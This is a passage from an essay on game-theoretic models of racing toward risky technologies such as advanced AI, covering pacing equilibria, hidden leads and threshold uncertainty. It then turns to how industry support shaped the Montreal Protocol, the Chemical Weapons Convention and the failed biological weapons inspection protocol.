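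Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its lead. This is hard to accept because Sputnik, a very public Soviet success, made the United States speed up its own satellite programme. They explain the difference by saying that the two countries were close in the space race but seemed far apart in missiles. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because anyone can judge the size of a gap afterwards to fit the outcome.

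The danger grows if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because part of the benefit of each state's caution then goes to its rival. Suppose both states' precautions count equally towards the overall risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability. Each then chooses 45 percent less safety than if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless safety was already at its maximum.

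### Safer technology and frustrated laggards

In both of these models, rivals choose their safety level once. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a version of the technology or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

Making the technology safer can increase the total danger if it removes rivals' reason for caution. In an example where two rival states have fairly low enmity, both always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle into deploying nothing while one is ahead and a weaker version if they draw level. An improvement that cuts the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore end this restraint.

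A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile tends to hold back. The danger comes from a laggard that is hostile and just capable enough to win by cutting corners, and the leader may take more risks to finish first. *The IAEA Solution*, a related study, describes a pact that might prevent this, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer to keep this bargain without enforcement. In a similar exchange under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up the bomb get help with civilian nuclear technology.

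Stafford and colleagues also found cases in which each state avoids the riskier versions only if it expects the other to avoid them too. They mention this in a footnote and focus on the safest outcome available. But if several outcomes are possible, we still need an explanation of which one rivals will reach.

### Two firms that can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. A September 2026 proposal to pace AI development by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, prompted the paper.

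At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Its current level is the safety line, and there is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below it. If that firm goes above the line, both firms face a yearly hazard λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may increase with the distance above the line. Pacing means moving along the line at speed *g*.

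Racing increases a firm's profit at a rate α per year, and a rival's racing reduces it at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when both race. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*.

The simplest case has a constant hazard above the line and two firms that start level on it. Measured in multiples of current yearly profit, the value of each firm is

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace

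1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)) if both race

Profits grow faster when both firms race, but the firms earn each year's profit only if no disaster has happened yet, so the hazard acts like a higher discount rate. Pacing is worth more when the hazard, λ, exceeds the extra growth from racing, (1 − *g*)(α − β). If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, profits grow by 10 percent a year with racing and 5 percent with pacing, so pacing is worth more once the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year.

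This comparison alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan on its own. It compares two joint outcomes, and a firm controls only its own speed. Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20 and *r* is 0.25, and neither firm ever changes course. Each firm's value is then:

| | Hazard 3% | Hazard 8% | Hazard 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
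| Both race | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| It races, its rival paces | 12.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| It paces, its rival races | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At a hazard of 3 percent, the firms do better racing together than pacing together. At 8 percent they face a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by racing no matter what the other did. At 20 percent the danger alone creates an assurance game.

Pacing is still possible at 8 percent because each firm can retaliate, as in the repeated games in the previous section. If one firm starts racing and its rival notices at once and races too, the first firm gets 4.3 instead of 7.7, which is less than the 5.0 it would have got by continuing to pace.

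Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Hazard | With the figures above | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% | Only pacing |

"Only pacing" means that pacing is an equilibrium and always racing isn't. Fudenberg and Koh do not rule out that some other plan is also an equilibrium. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

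Below the lower cutoff, no threat or promise can sustain permanent pacing, because either firm could guarantee itself more by racing, whatever its rival did. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. A firm that slows alone loses (1 − *g*)α of its yearly growth, and its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before. If the firms are level, slowing alone doesn't reduce the danger, since the rival continues past the safety line. A leader on the line can avoid the danger for a while by slowing until its rival catches up. Once the hazard is above 15 percent, the leader does better this way than by racing, even if the rival will never slow down, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

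Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh that uses different figures, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down. If it expects its rival to catch up and keep racing, slowing is worth 0.3396 and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it races. If it expects the rival to catch up and then pace, slowing leads to permanent safety, so it slows. An announcement or an unenforced agreement could therefore change the outcome by changing what the firms expect, without changing their payoffs.

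### Starting too late and making failure milder

Firms can also start pacing too late. If they are already above the safety line, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 8 percent, a joint pause is better than joint racing only if the firms are less than about seven months of full-speed work above the line. Beyond that, they would lose too much growth by waiting.

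Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent, because firms no longer have to slow down as much. Reducing the hazard above the line makes pacing harder to sustain. If a new safeguard cuts that hazard from 8 to 4 percent and *g* stays at 0.5, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that were pacing without any risk would start to race and face a 4 percent hazard every year. Stafford and colleagues found the same perverse effect.

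The discount rate matters less here than in the repeated games described earlier. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff. If the hazard keeps rising as the firms move further above the line, a more patient firm has more reason to pace, because it gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

### Leads that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new system stays hidden for a fixed lag before it becomes public, earns money and adds to the danger. A firm can use the lag to race in secret. With *g* at 0.5, a one-year lag lets it build a lead of half a year's full-speed work. The rival can respond by racing too, but it can't go faster than the first firm, so it never closes the gap.

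The constant-hazard figures used above give the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 6 months |
| 8% | About 20 months |
| 12% | A little over 5 years |

If the hazard is below 5 percent, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. At 15 percent or more, pacing can last at any lag because a secret race is too dangerous to be worthwhile. But joint racing also remains possible at every lag, so even a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint when progress is hidden.

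Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased systems. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model a team uses what it learns only once, to decide how much safety to give up. A firm that can change its speed at any time can also use information to respond to a rival's breach, and the rival knows this.

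A weakness of the lag model is that it treats an unreleased system as harmless. It therefore leaves out accidents inside a company's own laboratories, which outside evaluators could also look for.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where the safety line is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this kind of knowledge matters by having 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play for real money in groups of ten.

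Each player had €11 to spend on chips for the group and another €20 set aside. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid each player 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Players first proposed a group target and announced how much they would contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

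In ten of the groups, players knew both the threshold and the loss. In another ten, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. The other twenty groups paid without knowing the threshold, and a spinning wheel then set it between 100 and 200. Half of these twenty groups also faced an uncertain loss.

| | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
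| Known threshold, known loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Known threshold, uncertain loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Uncertain threshold, known loss | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Uncertain threshold, uncertain loss | 0 of 10 | 80 |

With a known threshold, a player who expected the others to do their share could save at most €6 by holding back and would lose €15. With an uncertain threshold, no single chip was decisive. Once a group had 100 chips, one more lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That chip cost €1 but was worth only 20 cents to its buyer, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5. It was worth €2 to the ten players together, so they faced a prisoner's dilemma again.

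Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. Among players who knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. About four in five of those who didn't know it contributed less than they had pledged, even though they had proposed higher group targets. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each did so because one player contributed far less than promised.

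In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg later varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that 40 percent of groups in that experiment succeeded when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's own experiment, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six, and some groups learned halfway through that the possible range had narrowed. This warning improved cooperation, though not reliably, when it narrowed the range to within 10 percent of the expected threshold, but not when it narrowed it only to within 30 percent.

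These experiments are only a rough guide to rivalry between firms or states. The stakes were small, and no player gained from another's loss, whereas firms in a technology race profit from being ahead. Firms would probably find it harder to cooperate, even with a known threshold. Still, the results suggest that rivals can cooperate without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know what would trigger it. Nobody has located such a threshold for advanced AI with nearly the precision these groups needed.

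### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The students shared the same uncertainty because they all knew how the wheel worked, but real competitors may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose one firm puts the yearly hazard at 8 percent and the other at 3 percent. By the first firm's estimate, joint pacing is worth 5.0 and joint racing 4.3, so it wants an agreement. By the second firm's estimate, joint racing is worth 5.6, so it doesn't want one.

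The two firms have different incentives, so the remedies for a prisoner's dilemma don't work on the second. The first firm can threaten to race if the second does, but this won't deter the second, which would rather have both race than both pace. Faster detection doesn't help either, because the second firm has no reason to hide that it is racing. The first firm could offer better evidence of the danger or pay the second for its restraint, but a firm that privately agrees about the danger might feign doubt to get a better offer.

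Disagreement between states about the danger can look like hostility. The commentary *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side may see a step as reasonable hedging while the other sees it as aggression. Even within one government, military planners, scientists and political leaders can differ in this way.

A description of a risk also often fits more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify which of six standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, could plausibly describe each of 604 AI risks involving several parties. The model selected an average of three games per risk, but it had been told to be inclusive, so this is weak evidence of how often real decision-makers disagree. Still, a short account of a risk leaves room for parties to disagree in good faith about which game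 they are in.

### More firms, new entrants and the public

Fudenberg and Koh's results cover only two firms. In their model, the most advanced firm determines the danger for everyone, so with more firms, a single one that raced would undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose each of five firms thinks every other firm has a 90 percent chance of holding back, independently of the rest. Each would then put the chance that all four others hold back at only 66 percent.

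A newcomer is harder to restrain than an established rival. If two firms slow down, a third can develop at full speed and catch up. In the model, a follower that catches up has a reason to stop because it has the same profits to protect as the leader. But a newcomer with few customers and large debts has less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from taking the lead. The established firms would then have to resume racing, buy the newcomer out or ask a government to restrain it.

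In the model, the only cost of a disaster is the end of the two firms' own profits, so the firms don't consider harm to the public. At a hazard of 3 percent a year, joint racing is more profitable for both firms, but it brings a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they took society's losses into account. They also show that for some profit and hazard rates, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing above the safety line than by pacing along it. So an agreement that both firms willingly keep could still put everyone else at risk.

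## When industry comes to favour control: ozone and chemical weapons

A firm may accept a limit, or even ask for one, if the limit also binds its competitors. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, opposed regulation for twelve years and then backed a treaty that phased out the gases. Chemical companies supported the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, while drug companies resisted inspections meant to enforce the ban on biological weapons. Without such commercial support, governments find it hard to build a treaty that is both large and demanding.

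### Why large treaties are hard to sustain

No authority can force a country to join a treaty, and members may leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett therefore studies treaties that countries would join and keep out of self-interest. But once others cooperate, each country does even better by free riding.

Suppose a hundred identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it *c* = 2.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of *b* = 1. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, but if all hundred cut, each gains 97.5.

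In this model, treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If *k* members cut, each gets *kb* − *c*, so members benefit from cutting only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*. Here *c*/*b* is 2.5, so the smallest group that will act has three members, each getting 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing to cut. They would therefore stop, and the country that left would forgo its gain of 0.5. If a fourth country joined, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5, so it stays out. In any larger group, a member could leave knowing that the rest would continue. The stable group size is therefore the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. Three countries cut, ninety-seven free-ride, and the world gets 292.5 out of a possible 9,750.

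All hundred countries could threaten to end their treaty if any of them left, but nobody would believe them, because the remaining 99 would each get 96.5 by keeping it and nothing by ending it. Between two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma, a threat to retaliate was credible because breaking the limit in reply to a breach was also the victim's best move.

A lower benefit makes the stable group larger. If *b* were 0.03, it would take 84 members to make cutting worthwhile, but full cooperation would then bring each country 0.5 instead of 97.5. The model predicts wide membership mainly where cooperation brings little gain. Downs and colleagues suspected something similar of treaties with excellent compliance. If *b* is larger than *c*, a country gains by cutting even when nobody else does.

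### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders in the goods concerned, and that this trade is worth 0.05 to each country in any pair. A country that joins still pays the net cost of 1.5 and loses its trade with those outside, but it regains its trade with every member. If *m* of the other 99 countries belong to the treaty, the gain from joining is

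0.05*m* − 0.05(99 − *m*) − 1.5

| Other countries in the treaty | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 10 | −5.45 |
| 40 | −2.45 |
| 64 | −0.05 |
| 65 | +0.05 |
| 90 | +2.55 |
| 99 | +3.45 |

The tipping point is 65 members, the number at which a country starts to do better inside the treaty than outside it. From then on, each country that joins makes joining more attractive to the rest. The trade ban has turned a free-rider problem into an assurance game with a hundred players. Governments can get past the tipping point by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only after enough of them have ratified it.

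A trade ban also hurts its own members, so outsiders may doubt that they will impose it. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo against countries that stay out of a climate agreement and found that it could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the embargo would have held the agreement together, but members had no interest in imposing it. Payments between members sometimes solved that problem. The threat of a trade ban is more credible when the members' own producers want it, as they may if they have had to stop making a product that foreign competitors still sell.

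### Twelve years of opposition to CFC limits

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded petrol, also led the work that produced the first CFC refrigerants in 1928. The gases were neither poisonous nor flammable, and manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs were stable enough to drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that each chlorine atom acts as a catalyst, destroying ozone again and again. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

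Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health, and repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements. Meanwhile the industry attacked the hypothesis and argued that regulation should wait for proof.

Many American consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays before the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, and cheap replacements existed, including other propellants and simple pumps. The European Community asked only for a 30 percent cut in CFC use in aerosols, so European producers kept much of a market that their American competitors had lost.

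CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foams. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them, and the Reagan administration let the proposal drop. At about the same time, DuPont stopped its research on substitutes after spending about $15 million. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have paid the difference while CFCs remained legal. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses had brought world production back to about its 1974 level.

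In May 1985, two months after governments signed the ozone convention, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. According to NASA, the lowest reading fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. Dobson units measure how much ozone lies overhead.

### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986 the Alliance said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. Within days DuPont went a little further and called for a limit on worldwide emissions. It also said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation gave companies a reason to develop them.

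The claim by DuPont's defenders that it followed the science fits the company's 1988 decision to stop producing CFCs well, but it can't explain the earlier change of 1986. The ozone hole had made the danger harder to dismiss, but in 1986 scientists still disagreed about its cause, and the aircraft measurements that pointed strongly to chlorine came a year later. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, was still telling three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a NASA-led scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production altogether.

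Critics think DuPont was looking for profit. CFCs brought it about $600 million a year, only some 2 percent of its revenue, and were an old, low-margin product that many firms could make. A ban would create a market for new and more expensive chemicals, and DuPont had more research capacity than most of its competitors. But the company had shelved its research on substitutes for years, which weakens this account. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, found no evidence for the popular story that it had secretly made a breakthrough. DuPont could expect to do well in developing substitutes, but it did not have one ready.

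The fear of unequal national rules best fits the industry's behaviour in 1986. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement gave the agency a 1987 deadline for deciding on new rules. American producers remembered the aerosol ban. If the EPA acted alone again, they would lose sales while European and Japanese firms carried on. Even a company that would have liked no regulation therefore had reason to prefer a treaty to rules that bound only American firms. This also explains why the industry first asked for a modest limit that applied to everyone.

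These motives could well have worked together. A company that expects limits at home has more reason to seek them abroad, and one that expects them everywhere has more reason to invest in substitutes. The public benefited in this case, although rules that suit established firms can be a sign of regulatory capture.

### The terms agreed at Montreal

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and halve it by the end of the decade. They also agreed to freeze their consumption of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little per person had an extra ten years to comply.

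The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so no country had to make costly cuts with only a few others.

From 1990 the treaty barred members from importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and it later barred imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. From 1993 a member that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them towards its own limit. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt from these restrictions. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, by most accounts out of concern for its export markets. Taiwan could not join as a state but followed the limits anyway.

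Even without these measures, the treaty's benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs. The EPA estimated in 1988 that it would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. In Barrett's model, this means the benefit of acting alone, *b*, was more than sixty times the cost, *c*, so the country had reason to act whatever others did. These figures depend heavily on the value the agency placed on lives saved many decades later, but the conclusion would hold even if that value were much lower.

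This raises doubt about how much the treaty itself changed. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made roughly the same early cuts voluntarily. That may be true of the rich countries in the first few years, but it is much less convincing for China and India, where few households yet owned a refrigerator and the governments planned for many more to have one. If those two countries had stayed out, new factories there could eventually have replaced much of the production that closed elsewhere.

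### Paying for participation and tightening the limits

China and India had little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

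The trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty, and the Fund lowered the cost of joining. *Expanding the Watch*, an article by the World Meteorological Organization, describes how an executive committee manages the money and carries out projects mainly through UN agencies and the World Bank. Developing countries hold half the committee's seats. The treaty also links their ability to comply to the money they receive, so donors that pay too little weaken their case for demanding compliance.

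Donors have become less generous. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the next three years would require $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion. Members agreed on $695 million in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is unspent funds from earlier years.

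The 1987 terms would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer, but they included an unusual procedure for tightening the controls. Panels of scientists and engineers, some of them from industry, review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then adjust the timetable for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most industrial and most developing members can decide, and the result binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

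In 1990 the members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for industrial countries, while developing countries had until 2010. World consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001.

Cuts also cost less than many firms had feared. Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications manufacturer, spent about $1 million to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and saved about $4 million. Barrett's simple model treats the cost of cutting as fixed, but a treaty can lower it by giving companies a reason to look for alternatives. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) uses a model closer to this history, in which countries invest in green technology over time while they continue to emit.

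A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060 and bring $459 billion in benefits to farming, fisheries and materials. The benefits figure does not include a monetary value for more than 300,000 avoided deaths from skin cancer.

### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. But in May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily account for the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

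Campaigners found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly back to their level before the rise.

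This success owed a good deal to luck. The breach went unreported for more than five years, and the two stations that located it happened to be downwind. Few stations covered the rest of the world, so scientists never identified the source of the remaining increase. Members did not need to impose trade sanctions, because China's government had its own laws against the production and a reputation to protect. The episode therefore supports Chayes and Chayes's view that exposure and pressure can restore compliance, but it does not show what would have happened if a government had ordered the cheating.

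Atmospheric measurements now also show higher emissions than countries report for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making some refrigerants. The Ozone Secretariat writes that members meeting in November 2026 encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more research. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

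### The ozone layer and the treaty today

The protocol has lasted almost four decades, and every UN member state has joined. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the listed ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs persist in the atmosphere for so long. A UN panel's last full review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), found that the amounts of chlorine and bromine from these substances in the lower atmosphere were still falling. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

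WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 review's projection that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

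The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty works. WMO (2026) describes the 2025 hole as one of the smallest in recent decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It reached 10.5 million square miles, according to The Pulse of NH. NASA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, told reporters that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

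One exemption in the treaty has become a larger problem than negotiators expected. It lets companies keep making ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, and this production is growing. Earlier projections assumed that 0.5 percent of it would escape into the air. Reimann (2026) estimates about 3.6 percent and calculates that such leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

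Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. In Kigali in 2016, members extended the treaty to these gases and agreed to cut their use by about 80 percent by 2047. American producers supported the amendment, and two of them, Honeywell and DuPont, held patents on a replacement refrigerant for car air conditioners. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

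### What Kyoto lacked

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no limits, and members placed no trade restrictions on non-members. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period. But members still had to negotiate the targets for that period, and a country could avoid the penalty by leaving. In December 2011, Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice that it would withdraw.

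The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. The benefits of controlling CFCs, by contrast, had far exceeded the costs.

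Climate negotiators could not have just copied the Montreal trade rules. Few companies made CFCs, and officials could list the products that contained them. But almost every product requires energy from fossil fuels, so a comparable ban would have covered most of world trade, and few countries outside the treaty would have believed the threat. Barrett, in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, criticises the Paris Agreement and its predecessors for giving countries too little assurance that others will act. The Kigali Amendment suggests a narrower approach, in which governments deal separately with a gas that has few producers and known substitutes.

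### Chemical makers and the 1993 convention

American chemical companies did not always favour arms control. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but allowed countries to keep it. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the American Chemical Society campaigned against the protocol, and the Senate set it aside in 1926. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

By the 1980s poison gas was a commercial liability for civilian chemical companies, which earned little from it but made many of the ingredients. Western firms provided some of the supplies for the gas that Iraq used against Iran from 1983, and a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. These scandals made new national export controls more likely, which would have burdened some companies more than their foreign competitors. In 1989 industry representatives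 met officials from more than sixty countries in Canberra and promised to support a complete ban.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and arranged trial visits to plants. Its members wanted rules that would let inspectors check for weapons without learning valuable production methods. The convention bans the production and possession of chemical weapons and requires companies that handle certain chemicals to declare their activities and admit inspectors.

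Like the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade with non-members. It sorts chemicals into lists by their danger and civilian uses. The second list includes ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents, and these ingredients also have modest civilian uses. Three years after the convention took effect, members had to stop trading chemicals on this list with non-members. Exporters of more widely used chemicals needed certificates from buyers in non-member countries.

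The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had ratified it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The figure was a lobby's estimate and amounted to only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, but it gave business-minded senators a reason to support an arms treaty. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

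The convention now has 193 members. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but international investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

### A biological weapons ban without inspection

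The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for such weapons in a country with nuclear arms. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspectors on its territory. Washington therefore seemed to give up very little by accepting a treaty without inspections.

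The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed weapons alongside vaccines and other legitimate products. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its height. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but other governments had no reliable way to settle the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later, the American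 biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, since equipment for growing vaccine strains can also grow germs for weapons, but they could have made it harder to hide. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian research, such as chambers for testing germs released by explosions.

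Members of the convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 210 pages. The draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and production sites. It would also have allowed an international body to make short visits to some of these sites and to investigate suspected violations.

American drug and biotechnology firms accepted investigations where there was strong evidence of a breach but opposed routine visits. A biotechnology company can lose far more from a single sample than a chemical company can, because a competitor can grow a stolen microbe. The firms also feared that a visit alone would bring an innocent site under suspicion. Unlike the chemical convention, the draft protocol offered them no protected market in return, and if it failed, they could continue selling abroad as before.

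The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the visits would not catch determined cheats and would put defence research and company secrets at risk. Other members saw little point in continuing without the United States, and the negotiations ended.

### Industry pressure or military calculation?

The contrast between chemical and drug companies seems to explain why only one treaty has inspections, but military interests favoured much the same outcome. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up even the right to retaliate with gas once the treaty took effect. After that, the convention's main value to the United States was that it would disarm other countries.

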